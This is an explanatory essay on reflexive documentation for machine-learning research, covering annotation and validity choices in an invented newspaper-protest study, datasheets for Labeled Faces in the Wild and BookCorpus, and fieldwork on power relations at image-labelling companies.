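# Reflexive documentation for researchers who use machine learning: recording data curation, model choices and validity checks

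## What reflexive documentation asks of researchers who use machine learning

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that somebody wrote down. Historians, physicians, sociologists and many others use it to sort texts, read images and make predictions from records too numerous to go through by hand. They make many decisions that have no single correct answer, such as which records to leave out, what a category covers, and how many errors of each kind to accept. Cambo and Gergle (2022) point out in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* that researchers often neither recognise these decisions as choices nor disclose them.

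Reflexivity means examining how one's own position, discipline and working conditions shape the knowledge one produces. Reflexive documentation records research choices and the reasons, assumptions and relations behind them, in a way that lets the writing change those choices. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) use "documentation" to mean both the document that passes between the people who make and use a dataset and the activity of writing it, in which those people make explicit the routines they take for granted. They caution that reflection and documentation can each happen without the other.

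### The choice moments in a study

Much of this research uses supervised learning, in which every example comes with the answer the program should give. A historian with scans of several million newspaper articles, for instance, might want to know how often people held street protests between 1900 and 1914. She has people read 5,000 of the articles and label each one "protest report" or "other". A learning algorithm then adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's answers match most of those labels. The finished model, called a classifier, sorts the millions of unread articles.

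Cambo and Gergle borrow the term "choice moment" from qualitative research for a point in a study where several options are defensible and the choice affects the result. The historian's first choice moments come in data curation, which covers selecting, collecting, cleaning, labelling and maintaining the data. She has to pick the newspapers, decide what to do with pages that the text-recognition software garbled, and define protest, including whether it covers a strike where nobody marches or a funeral that ends in a riot.

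Two students do the labelling. A person who attaches labels to data is an annotator, and the company or researcher who orders the work and sets the categories is the requester, in this case the historian. To see whether the students understand the categories alike, she can compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of articles on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose both read the same 200 articles, each marks 20 as protest reports, and they agree on 184. Observed agreement is 0.92, but chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. She has to decide whether 0.56 is good enough, since Cambo and Gergle find no measure or cut-off that data scientists apply consistently. She must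 also give each of the 16 disputed articles a single label, by a vote or by her own ruling, and the algorithm will be trained on those labels with no record of the disagreement.

Next she divides the articles into 3,500 for training, 500 for comparing candidate models (the validation set), and 1,000 that she sets aside until the end (the test set). Newspapers of the period reprinted the same agency telegrams word for word. If one copy of a telegram is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model is effectively tested on text it was trained on. This is called leakage, which occurs when a model is trained on information it would not have in real use, and it inflates the model's test score. She can prevent this by keeping all copies of a telegram in the same set.

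The choice of model comes with assumptions too. Logistic regression on word counts, one of the simplest methods, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so it ignores word order. A large language model takes order and context into account, but it is hard to tell why it flagged a given article.

The researcher then has to state what counts as success. Suppose her test set of 1,000 articles contains 100 protest reports, and the classifier flags 110 articles, 80 of them correctly. It classifies 95% of all articles correctly, but that figure means little because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%. Its recall, the share of true protest reports it finds, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 73%. If she lowers the threshold for a flag, the classifier might find 92 of the 100 reports but wrongly flag 138 other articles. A historian who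 plans to read every flagged article would probably accept that, but one who plans to count protests by machine and plot them by year would not.

A good test score does not establish construct validity or external validity. Construct validity is whether a label or score measures the concept it is said to measure. If the students marked every article with a crowd in it as a protest report, the classifier finds crowds. Even a perfect classifier of protest reports counts what editors printed, which may differ a good deal from what happened. External validity is whether a finding holds outside the data and setting in which it was obtained. Findings from twelve city dailies may not hold for village weeklies, or for papers printed after censorship began in August 1914.

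### Situated knowledge and reflexive sociology

The call for researchers to account for their own part in such choices is older than the technology and grew out of a dispute over objectivity. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) described feminist critics of science as caught between two positions. They could treat every scientific claim as a move in a power struggle, but then they could not say that any account of the world was better than another. Or they could insist on a better and truer science. Haraway wanted to acknowledge that all knowledge has a history while keeping "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world.

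Haraway approached the problem through a comparison with eyesight. Every eye and every instrument sees from a particular place and in a particular way. Colour photographs of the outer planets, for example, are reassembled from digital signals. She used the term "god trick" for presenting a picture as if it came from nowhere. She concluded that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", because people who say where they stand can be held to account for what they claim to see. Cambo and Gergle see the god trick in marketing that presents a machine learning model trained on enough data as a neutral, global view. The historian would perform it with a chart titled "Protests by year, 1900–1914" that did not mention the twelve editors and two students. Such a chart hides positionality, the social, cultural and professional standpoint from which a person judges. Cambo and Gergle apply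 the term to models as well.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu came to a similar demand through fieldwork. Jérôme Bourdieu and Johan Heilbron, who edited his posthumous collection *Return to Reflexivity* (2025), trace it to Algeria during the War of Independence, where the usual survey and ethnographic procedures were almost impossible to apply and he constantly had to ask how the war was affecting his data and himself. They list three kinds of assumption that researchers bring to their work without noticing. The first comes from social position, which includes class origin, gender and the path that led someone into research. The second comes from the academic field, with its received ideas and each scholar's place in it. The third and deepest comes from *skholè*, the leisure that keeps scholars at a distance from the pressures of the world they study. Susen (2016), in *The Sociological Challenge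 of Reflexivity in Bourdieusian Thought*, explains that this distance leads scholars to see the world as a spectacle to interpret and to miss that the people in it face it as a set of practical problems.

All three could distort the newspaper study. The historian reads only the majority language, so she may not notice which papers are missing. Her colleagues count events, so counting seems natural. She works at a desk, far from the events, so a crowd outside a bakery looks to her like a symbolic act, though some of the people may only have wanted bread.

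### A researcher's confession and a field's habits

Researchers most often meet reflexivity in the positionality statement, a paragraph listing their nationality, gender, training and sympathies. In the abstract of *Participant Objectivation*, Bourdieu contrasted "scientific" reflexivity with the "narcissistic" kind, and proposed using the tools of social science to study the researcher's private self less than the field and the biases it rewards in its members. He reasoned that introspection relies on the faculty in doubt. A scholar who trusts her own lucidity will not find a prejudice that her whole discipline shares by looking inward. She would do better to investigate herself as she would anyone else, with statistics, observation and archives. The historian, for example, could count the places her twelve papers mention and compare the list with the census.

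In *Race and reflexivity*, Emirbayer and Desmond (2011) likewise argue that when researchers who study race consider how their own racial identity or class affects their work, they address only the first of the three levels and still have to examine the disciplinary and scholastic ones. Bourdieu also sees reflexivity as collective work, and Susen stresses that it is meant to strengthen claims to objectivity. Miceli and colleagues applied this version of reflexivity to companies that label images, where the relevant relations are those between requesters, managers and annotators.

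Some people who favour reflexivity have criticised the personal version. Alejandro, in *The Future of Reflexivity in Practice*, warns against token acknowledgements of bias that reassure researchers they are morally aware but leave their methods unchanged. A blog post from the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester cites Gani and Khan (2024) to make a similar point, that confessional accounts of positionality tempt researchers into performance and should be followed by action.

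### Taking the questions into data work

Boyd's *QUINTA* (2025) offers researchers one way to move from statements about themselves to decisions about data. QUINTA stands for Quantitative Intersectional Data; intersectionality is the study of how race, gender, class and other social positions act in combination. Boyd divides a data project into design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. At every stage, researchers ask who is in the data, how the methods embed and amplify inequality, and how they themselves are positioned in relation to the data. At the cleaning stage, for instance, the third question becomes whom the cleaning silences or amplifies, why, and how to fix it.

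Boyd tries this out on tweets about #metoo. The popular account begins with a tweet by the actress Alyssa Milano in October 2017, although the activist Tarana Burke had started the movement in 2006. Earlier studies mostly sampled tweets at random, which favours the most active users. Boyd instead started from Burke's and Milano's accounts and followed the mentions outwards, then built a network of hashtags. When she deleted the tags with few connections, as is usual, the conversation already familiar from the mass media remained. When she instead deleted #metoo, the best-connected tag, the number of links fell from 83 to 65 and tags such as #metooqueer, #metoomuslim and #metoodisabled became visible.

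The comparison is good evidence that a routine cleaning step can determine whose conversation a reader sees. It is weaker evidence that the questions change researchers' choices, because Boyd set out to find the smaller communities and designed both routes herself. We can't tell whether answering the questions would have led a researcher without that aim to choose differently.

Her paper contains both kinds of reflexive writing. In a positionality statement, she describes herself as a person of colour, trained mainly in computer science, who works from the United States. In her notes on cleaning, she reports that she kept only English tweets, which excluded writers in East Asian languages most of all and probably affected Spanish speakers in the United States too. The statement hints at where to look for gaps, and the notes identify a specific one that another researcher could fill. Boyd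 warns that the work can take more time than a project has, and that QUINTA could become "a fig leaf" if used carelessly. The questions also omit who did the labelling and on what terms, which is where Bourdieu's collective version would begin.

### Two ways to write the same entry

Researchers already have standard places to record such things. A datasheet is a document answering set questions on a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A model card is a short document on a trained model's intended use, evaluation and limits. A dataset card is a short public description of a dataset, usually shown on its repository page, and Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. Researchers can fill in any of them plainly or reflexively. For the invented newspaper study, the two kinds of entry might read like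 this:

| | Plain entry | Reflexive entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Articles from 12 newspapers, 1900–1914. | "I took these 12 because the national library had already scanned them. All are city dailies in the majority language, and they seldom covered farm strikes or protests in the mining villages. I rejected three union weeklies because the software garbles their scans. If a hand search of one weekly for 1911 shows that the dailies missed more than a fifth of its protests, I will pay for new scans and retrain." |
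| Model | Logistic regression on word counts. | "A large language model found five more of the 50 protest reports in the validation set. I rejected it because I cannot read its reasons off as I can read word weights, and because the supplier may withdraw it before anyone repeats my work. My department also teaches logistic regression, and I tried nothing else. If the five extra reports share a type, such as protests led by women, I will switch." |
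| Validity | Kappa 0.56; recall 80%, precision 73%. | "The annotators split over strikes without a march. I ruled these out, which removes most of what farm workers did. Both annotators are my students and neither argued. I kept copies of each telegram together, but I tested on no paper outside the 12. If recall on a thirteenth falls below 60%, I will limit my claims to the 12 dailies." |

The plain entries are accurate, and a reader would need them to repeat the study, but they contain nothing to disagree with. A reader learns from the reflexive entries that the students had reason to keep quiet, and that the count's definition excludes most of the farm workers' protests. Each reflexive entry also names a finding that would reverse or narrow a decision, and writing this down can affect the research. For example, a historian who writes that a hand search of one weekly would settle the matter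 may notice that she could do the search in an afternoon.

### Lynch's objection

The sociologist Michael Lynch doubted that any of this brings researchers nearer the truth. In *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge* (2000), he observed that scholars use "reflexivity" to mean many different things, and that in one ordinary sense everything people say and do is reflexive, so nobody can claim it as a distinction. Self-examination, like any other inquiry, starts from a position and carries assumptions, and a second round would carry its own. A researcher who claims to be reflexive therefore gains no special access to the facts and no authority over colleagues who make no such claim.

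This is a strong objection to the positionality statement, and to any suggestion that readers should trust the historian more because she has confessed. A defender of reflexive documentation can accept it and still defend recording the reasons for her decisions, because readers can check and contest those reasons whatever they think of her character. Anyone can do the count in the union weekly for 1911, and the result will not depend on how honestly she examined herself. A record of the options she rejected also helps outsiders check her work. Cambo and Gergle describe multiverse analysis, in which researchers run a study under every reasonable combination of choices to see whether the result holds, and an outsider who wants to do that needs to know which alternatives the historian considered.

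This reply applies only to reasons specific enough to turn out wrong. A statement like "I am aware of my biases" cannot be tested. A researcher can also invent a respectable reason after the fact, and while readers may catch a false statement about the newspapers, they are unlikely to catch one about her motives. The reply also doesn't show that writing the entry improves the study. Alejandro finds that the field still has no clear criteria for whether reflexivity works and little guidance for computational research. She proposes comparing the decisions researchers make before and after a reflexive exercise.

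## Datasheets: recording how a set of face photographs was made

Researchers often train or test a model on data that other people collected for another purpose, and may know little about the data beyond its name and size. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators release a datasheet with each dataset. They circulated a first draft in March 2018, revised the datasheet's questions over about two years, and published the final text in 2021.

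Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the name from electronics, where a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their draft of January 2020 explains the comparison. Engineers can describe every capacitor with the same idealised mathematics, but real capacitors depart from it, and a departure that is harmless in one circuit may ruin another. A skew in a dataset can likewise affect whatever a researcher builds on it. The comparison is weaker for testing. Buyers can compare two suppliers' figures because international standards specify how manufacturers must test a component, whereas the creators of a dataset answer the questions about their own work in their own words.

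Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets for both the creators and the users of a dataset. They want creators to reflect on their assumptions and on the harm the data could do, and users to learn whether the data suit their task. Asking creators to reflect makes the datasheet a form of reflexive documentation, and it is why Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in the answers. Other researchers have since disputed that position.

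### The seven groups of questions

The questions follow the life of a dataset, from the reasons for making it to its upkeep after release.

| Group | What the creators report | What the answers should bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The purpose of the dataset, who made it and who paid for it | The creators' reasons and the funder's interests |
| Composition | What each item is, how many there are, what is missing, what larger set they come from, and which groups of people appear | Whether the data suit a user's task, and whether they include private or sensitive information |
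| Collection process | How and when the creators acquired the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed | How someone else could build a similar dataset, and whether anyone asked the people in it |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators removed, converted or labelled, and whether they kept the raw data | Whether the processing rules out a task: text reduced to word counts, for example, is no use for studying word order |
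| Uses | Past tasks, other possible tasks, and tasks to avoid | Risks that a user might not see |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and under what licence or restrictions | What a user may lawfully do with the data |
| Maintenance | Who hosts and corrects the data, and how long they keep information about people | Whether anyone has planned for the years after release |

Creators skip questions that do not apply to their dataset. A dataset of star positions, for example, needs no answers about consent because it does not relate to people. Gebru and colleagues interpret "relates to people" broadly, however, and include any text that a person wrote.

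### Reading the questions before there is any data

In the January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, answer each group of questions during the stage it concerns, and change their plans if an answer reveals a problem.

Suppose the historian who wants to count protests in old newspapers reads this question from the group on uses before she orders any scans: "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Her list has twelve city dailies, so she would have to answer that nobody should use the data to count protests in villages. If village protests matter to her, she can still add some rural weeklies. If she first read the question two years later, with 5,000 articles labelled, she would give the same answer, but as a warning to others.

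In the published version, creators read the questions on composition and collection before they collect data, but they need not read those on cleaning and labelling until they are about to do that work. The historian could then find out too late that her scans do not show where one article ends and the next begins, which her students need to know for labelling. Gebru and colleagues still say that creators may alter the process as they reflect on it. They report that researchers have released datasets with datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM have begun trying them internally, but they describe no dataset that its creators changed because of a question. A later experiment with engineers tested whether datasheets affect what people notice.

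### How companies and lawyers changed the questions

Gebru and colleagues first tried the questions on two well-known datasets, then gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies, and reviewed them with lawyers. They reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no, and added a group of questions about uses.

Gebru and colleagues also removed the group of legal and ethical questions that ended an early draft. In it, they had asked whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and whether it unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group. The product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were mixed in with the ordinary ones for each stage, so they were moved there. After the lawyers commented, Gebru and colleagues replaced the questions about compliance with questions about relevant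 facts, such as whether anyone had notified the people in the data.

This probably produces more answers. An employee can report that nobody sent a notice without judging her employer's legal position. But the creators also have less to judge. The early draft asked them whether their dataset was unfair to anyone and what they had done about it. The published version asks whether anything about the data could lead a later user to treat people unfairly, which shifts attention from the creators' conduct to the user's.

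Another question from the early draft was later dropped. Creators had to say whether the way they collected and processed the data achieved their stated purpose and, if not, what the limitations were. Gebru and colleagues answered it for a set of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had assembled at Cornell University for research on sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Pang and Lee took the reviews from one internet newsgroup and used the reviewers' star ratings as labels. They kept only the strongly positive and strongly negative reviews.

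Gebru and colleagues called the result "a highly biased sample" of all the texts that express feeling, and doubted that a model trained on it would work on book or hotel reviews or personal emails. This is a frank answer about external validity. The question behind it is the most reflexive in any of the drafts, because it requires creators to compare what they wanted with what they got. In the published version, creators can describe their purpose under motivation and the dataset's limits under uses without comparing the two.

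### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on a second dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Gary Huang, Manu Ramesh, Tamara Berg and Erik Learned-Miller released it in 2007 for research on recognising faces in ordinary rather than posed pictures. Programs tested on it get two photographs and have to decide whether they show the same person. Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet themselves from existing papers and web pages, and included it in the January 2020 draft.

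According to the answers on processing, the images came from an earlier collection, which Berg had made with software that gathered pictures and captions from news articles on the web. The Viola–Jones detection program searched the pictures for faces. A human operator then deleted anything that was not a face and any face they could not name from the caption. The creators removed duplicate pictures, merged name variants such as "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara", cropped each picture around the face and resized it to 250 by 250 pixels. Finally, they drew pairs at random, some showing the same person and others two different people.

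A user can infer several of the dataset's limits from these steps. The detector found few faces in profile, or seen from above or below, so the photographs are less varied than "in the wild" suggests. Gebru and colleagues add that the detector may make systematic errors by race, gender or age. The caption rule excluded anyone the newspapers had photographed but not named, which presumably favoured politicians and celebrities over bystanders.

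In the section on composition, Gebru and colleagues asked whether the dataset identifies groups within its population, "for example, by age, gender", and how large they are. The creators had released no such figures, so Gebru and colleagues took them from a later study. For that study, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the age, gender and race of the person in each image. By those judgements, 77.5% of the people are male, and 83.5% are White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Only 1.57% are aged 20 or under, which makes the dataset a poor choice for a researcher who wants to recognise schoolchildren.

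The test procedure shows why she needs the number. No person appears in both the training and the test data, which prevents the kind of leakage that reprinted telegrams could cause in the newspaper study. For the final result, researchers divide the data into ten subsets, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on each subset once. They then report the mean accuracy and its standard error:

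μ̂ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10  and  S_E = σ̂ / √10

Here p₁ to p₁₀ are the percentages of pairs that the program classified correctly in each subset, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of those ten results. If the standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, the standard error is about 0.6, so a lead of 0.3 points over another program is little evidence that the program is better. But all ten subsets come from the same news photographs, which include hardly any children, so the standard error can be tiny even if the program fails on most children.

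The answers about the people in the photographs are less satisfactory. Gebru and colleagues answered that the people had not consented to being in the dataset, and explained that the pictures were already public. Whether there was any ethical review is unknown. The question of whether anyone notified the people is also answered "unknown", though another answer states that nobody explicitly informed them. Asked about sensitive data, such as racial origin, Gebru and colleagues replied that the dataset contains nothing confidential because everything came from news stories. This doesn't address race, which a public photograph can still show, and the same datasheet has a table of the races that the workers assigned. The datasheet rules out using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

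All this would help a user, but most of it is what the previous section called plain entries. Gebru and colleagues had no part in making the dataset, so they could report that the creators used the Viola–Jones detector, but not which alternatives the creators had considered or why they rejected them. They chose this dataset largely because its documentation was unusually good, which made the answers easy to find. The photographs had also been in circulation for over a decade, so the answers came too late to affect how the creators collected them. The datasheet shows how much a later reader can recover from good records, but it does not test whether creators who read the questions first will build a better dataset.

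The published paper leaves this datasheet out and keeps only the one for the film reviews. It also replaces "Unknown" with a statement that the information is unknown to the datasheet's authors, so a reader no longer has to wonder whether the creators themselves might know the answer.

### Three disclaimers that the published paper drops

In the January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues say that the questions are not a checklist and that the answers are useful only if creators are forthcoming. They also say that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains, and that it does not demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough information to show that construct validity is lacking. None of these statements is in the published version. The closest equivalents there are that the questions are not prescriptive and that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias.

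The datasheet for the face photographs illustrates several limits of datasheets. Someone ticking boxes would find an answer on sensitive data and move on. The datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one answer and 5,649 in a table. The same table lists 1,680 people with two or more pictures and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749, so 5,649 is evidently a slip, but only the image files could prove it. Construct validity is also limited, because a high score measures how well a program compares faces that one detector had already found, mostly seen from the front, in pictures of people whom newspapers named. A reader can infer from the datasheet that this is narrower than recognising faces in everyday life, but no question requires the creators to say so.

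The published version also makes a weaker claim about repeating a study. According to the draft, a researcher without access to the data could use the datasheet to reconstruct the dataset. In the published text, she can use it to create an alternative dataset with similar characteristics, which is more realistic for photographs from news stories that may since have disappeared from the web.

### BookCorpus, documented years late

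Some datasets come into wide use before anyone has written much about them. Bandy and Vincent's 2021 paper, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*, answered the datasheet questions for one of these, BookCorpus. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues had built it around 2014 from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books, to train a program that matches film dialogue with passages in novels. Google later used it to train the language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. The original description was a short paragraph and six summary statistics, including the number of books (11,038) and words (about 985 million).

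Bandy and Vincent obtained the files and counted 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, usually twice, and six appeared five times. Over a third of the 11,038 books were extra copies. Anyone who split the collection at random into training and test sets would have put copies of the same novel in both.

Bandy and Vincent also found 98 empty files. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues had meant to include only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, including 291 with fewer than 10,000 words, which suggests that much of the text was missing. Romance was heavily over-represented compared with a newer version of the collection. Bandy and Vincent point out that there is no correct proportion of romance, and that a user has to judge the mix by what the data are for.

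They also found copyright notices. One sentence forbidding redistribution of the book for commercial or non-commercial purposes appeared 111 times. Taken literally, such notices would have kept many of the books out of the collection.

Bandy and Vincent added their own questions to the standard ones and marked them with a plus sign. Gebru and colleagues ask who created the dataset, and Bandy and Vincent also asked who created the books in it and for what purpose, so their datasheet covers the writers as well as the people who gathered the data. Many of the writers had licensed their work for the reader's personal enjoyment only, and one of them, on learning of BookCorpus, said that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

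Researchers can count what a dataset contains long after it was made, but it is harder to find out why its creators chose those contents. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues wrote that they excluded shorter books to filter out noisier stories. Bandy and Vincent noticed that Smashwords offers a filter for books "Over 20K words", and think the threshold probably came from there. Both explanations may be true. If 20,000 words was a judgement about quality, someone could test whether shorter books are noisier, but if Zhu, Kiros and colleagues simply used the filter available, they may never have considered 15,000. A sentence written at the time would have shown how they chose the threshold. Bandy and Vincent also had to answer "unknown" to the questions of who collected the data, what they were paid and when they did it.

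Documentation written after a dataset's release can also contain errors. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books in BookCorpus. They multiplied the number of different books by the ratio of authors to free books in a newer Smashwords collection (29,272 to 65,556), but typed 7,815 books instead of 7,185, which would have given about 3,208 authors. The mistake is harmless, and a reader can find it in a minute because they printed the calculation, whereas the duplicates in BookCorpus were hard to spot from a table that gave only the total.

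Few people could have repeated the count, because Zhu, Kiros and colleagues had withdrawn the official copy. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security flaw in the website, which they reported. Not everyone who uses the data will come across a conference paper about it. In *Updating the dataset structure and considerations for using the data*, Yalagach proposed adding the findings to BookCorpus's public card on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models.

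### Questions for language, speech and annotation

A general form misses details that matter for particular kinds of data, so several researchers have written more specialised ones. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask which variety of a language a dataset contains, and who the speakers and annotators were. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding these questions to a datasheet for language data. The creators of the film review dataset would then have to say whose English it contained. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, add questions for speech recordings, on matters such as accent, dialect and speech impairment. Without them, a datasheet could report a thousand hours of spoken English without showing that almost none of the speakers stammer.

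*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on annotation, which it divides into five stages: formulating the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. It starts from the objection that requesters treat online workers as interchangeable, choosing them by quality scores and recording little about who they are. Over 60% of these workers in the United States are women, while in most other countries the majority are men, so a requester's choice of location affects the mix of men and women who decide what counts as harassment.

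The research they review suggests that this can alter the labels. In one study, graduate students of social work and people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods looked for signs of a path to violence in the same kind of Twitter images, posted by young people involved in gangs. The students' labels differed significantly from the local annotators' labels, even though the students had training in the task. Expertise can also cause errors. Medical experts were more likely than lay people to mark a text as stating a connection between two medical terms when it did not, because they already knew of the connection. The right annotator therefore depends on what the label is supposed to measure, which is a question of construct validity.

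Applying Díaz and colleagues' approach to the face photographs would mean asking about the three workers who judged each person's race. The datasheet names the marketplace where the researchers found them, but not the workers' countries or how disagreements were resolved. It also omits their pay, which Gebru and colleagues ask for in their question about who collected the data. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys that put the median wage for such work at roughly two dollars an hour, and one in which 94% of workers had had work rejected or had not been paid.

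These conditions can affect the data. Workers often assume that the requester knows best because the requester supplied both the data and the categories, so when an instruction is unclear, they tend to guess what the requester would say instead of raising the problem. The historian's students may have done the same with strikes that had no march. A datasheet can record that annotators agreed without showing that they were guessing the same person's opinion, and Miceli and colleagues criticise the datasheet's questions for missing such power relations.

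## Image-labelling companies: decisions that never reach the record

Many researchers and companies pay an outside firm to label their images, so the people who choose the categories may never meet the people who apply them. In 2021, Miceli and colleagues proposed reflexive documentation to record who could overrule whom, which they thought datasheets left out.

The proposal came out of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that collect and label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, mostly refugees from the Middle East, who earned a fee per picture or annotation. Both practise "impact sourcing", a form of outsourcing in which companies deliberately hire people from marginalised groups.

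Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at each company, watching managers brief, train and correct workers. They also conducted thirty interviews. Sixteen were long interviews with workers and managers at the two companies, and fourteen were expert interviews: four with managers of large labelling companies in Kenya, India and Iraq, six with computer vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States, and four with people at the same two companies about clients' role.

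### An order for five "ethnicities"

A Western European maker of identification systems ordered photographs of faces from the Sofia company. It asked for variety and specified five "ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. Eva, the company's founder (all the names are code names), told the researchers that it was "very debatable" whether these five could classify people around the world. The order went ahead anyway. The client wrote the instructions, project managers passed them on, and workers started looking for faces to match. Nobody negotiated over whether the categories fitted the people in the photographs or the workers' own beliefs.

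The client may have had a decent reason for searching across five groups. Software trained on a narrow range of faces often does worse on other faces, and such a search guards against that better than no plan. In that case the five groups are a quota, and anyone who later uses them to sort strangers by race is misusing them. If the client meant them as a classification, it needed to explain where a Brazilian of Japanese descent belongs and why one label should cover both Tamils and Koreans. A later user who has only the photographs and labels can't tell which was intended. The dataset's creators could truthfully say that it identifies five groups without answering that question. Eva's doubt would have been more useful to that user, but she voiced it to a visiting researcher.

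Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, had already described a similar client order from the same fieldwork. A Bulgarian client wanted the Sofia company to label faces in pictures like those on a mobile phone by sex, age and ethnicity. It emailed a list of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list had no obvious category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the company's annotators came from. The age groups also overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be either a "boy" or a "man".

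Ali, who managed the project, nevertheless called it easy. When the researcher asked how he could tell that a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes. No annotator had asked him any questions. Eva said that when in doubt, the company obeyed the client, whose interpretation was usually "the one that makes sense".

The Buenos Aires company worked in much the same way. Annotators took their doubts to a reviewer, who asked the team leader, who asked a quality analyst, who asked the client. One reviewer, Elisabeth, remembered being certain of an interpretation until a client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along, and described the disagreement about meaning as her own mistake.

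Workers deferred to the client even when it gave them no categories. A prospective client asked a Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in a video of a petrol station and let the team decide how to classify them. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an SUV was a car. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted one type of vehicle, which left too few reviewers to check the counts.

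In the 2020 study, Miceli and colleagues suggested that documentation should state whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the categories, who settled disagreements, and who decided that a label was correct. For the phone pictures, almost every answer would be "the client". A user would learn more from this than from a list of seven ethnicities, but still wouldn't know why the client chose those seven.

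### What companies write down, and what it costs them

The labelling companies did keep records. Soo, a manager in Kenya, had a "lessons learned" folder where he could look up a flaw from a project five years earlier. The Sofia company wrote "scope of work" documents to prove what a client had ordered, in case the client later demanded more. It had also released two datasets publicly as marketing, and Eva thought some account of where those images came from "might be nice". The Buenos Aires company used its records mainly to measure its workers' performance.

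None of these purposes requires a record of why a category was chosen. A contractor who wants protection in a dispute has to show that the client asked for five groups, not that five was a sensible number. Clients also treat details of their products as confidential. Anna, an intern who was assessing the Sofia company's impact, thought the company would document its work more openly if customers demanded it, but she had never heard of a customer who did.

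Cost was another obstacle, and the computer vision companies were the least willing to bear it. Andre, an engineer at an American start-up that makes scanners for contaminated hands, ranked documentation below the work that kept the company successful. Emmanuel, who works on waste-sorting equipment in Barcelona, said that his company had not planned for it and that he could not drop a deadline to do it. Nati estimated that a client might buy 80 hours for a job lasting a week or two, and that documentation would take 20 of them. If a reflexive record takes even longer, the client would have to pay for it, since no other party has money to spare for more than a quarter of the job.

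People also struggled to find or understand what others had written. In Buenos Aires, three documents repeated a project's objectives and two systems listed its members, so every staff change required several corrections. Employees documented whatever they remembered, and their colleagues did not know where to look for it. In Sofia, Eva heard complaints that workers skipped the training documents or asked questions that the documents already answered. She attributed this partly to weak English and little schooling. The same barrier would keep those workers from contributing to a reflexive record, although they might be the first to notice that a category did not fit.

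### Questions for the team that took the order

In response, Miceli and colleagues want everyone who takes part in producing a dataset to contribute to a shared document, which would travel between the companies. They also want reflection to be part of the job, because workers and engineers will otherwise go on treating it as a burden. For its content they turn to Bourdieu's three sources of bias. They do not supply a form, but a team could turn each source into a question. For the five "ethnicities", the results might look like this:

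| Source of bias | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social position | Who could have changed the five categories, and what would objecting have cost them? | The founder had doubts, but her company lived on clients' orders. The collectors earned a fee per picture, so every minute spent objecting was unpaid. |
| The field's habits | Why must each face have exactly one ethnicity, and why one of these five? | Classification software needs categories that exclude one another. Only the client knows whether anyone considered skin tone or region of birth instead. |
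| The scholar's distance | What did we make that we now describe as something we found? | Workers searched for faces that fitted five labels, so the finished collection will seem to confirm that faces come in five kinds. |

The question about social position is the hardest to answer honestly because the client will read the answer. A freelancer who writes that she can't risk contradicting the client takes that risk by writing it. Miceli and colleagues hope that reflexive documentation will help people in weak positions speak up. They also give companies reasons to adopt it, since records preserve know-how when staff leave, help settle disputes, and provide an audit trail if a product causes a scandal. But a company can get most of these benefits from plain records, without asking anyone about power.

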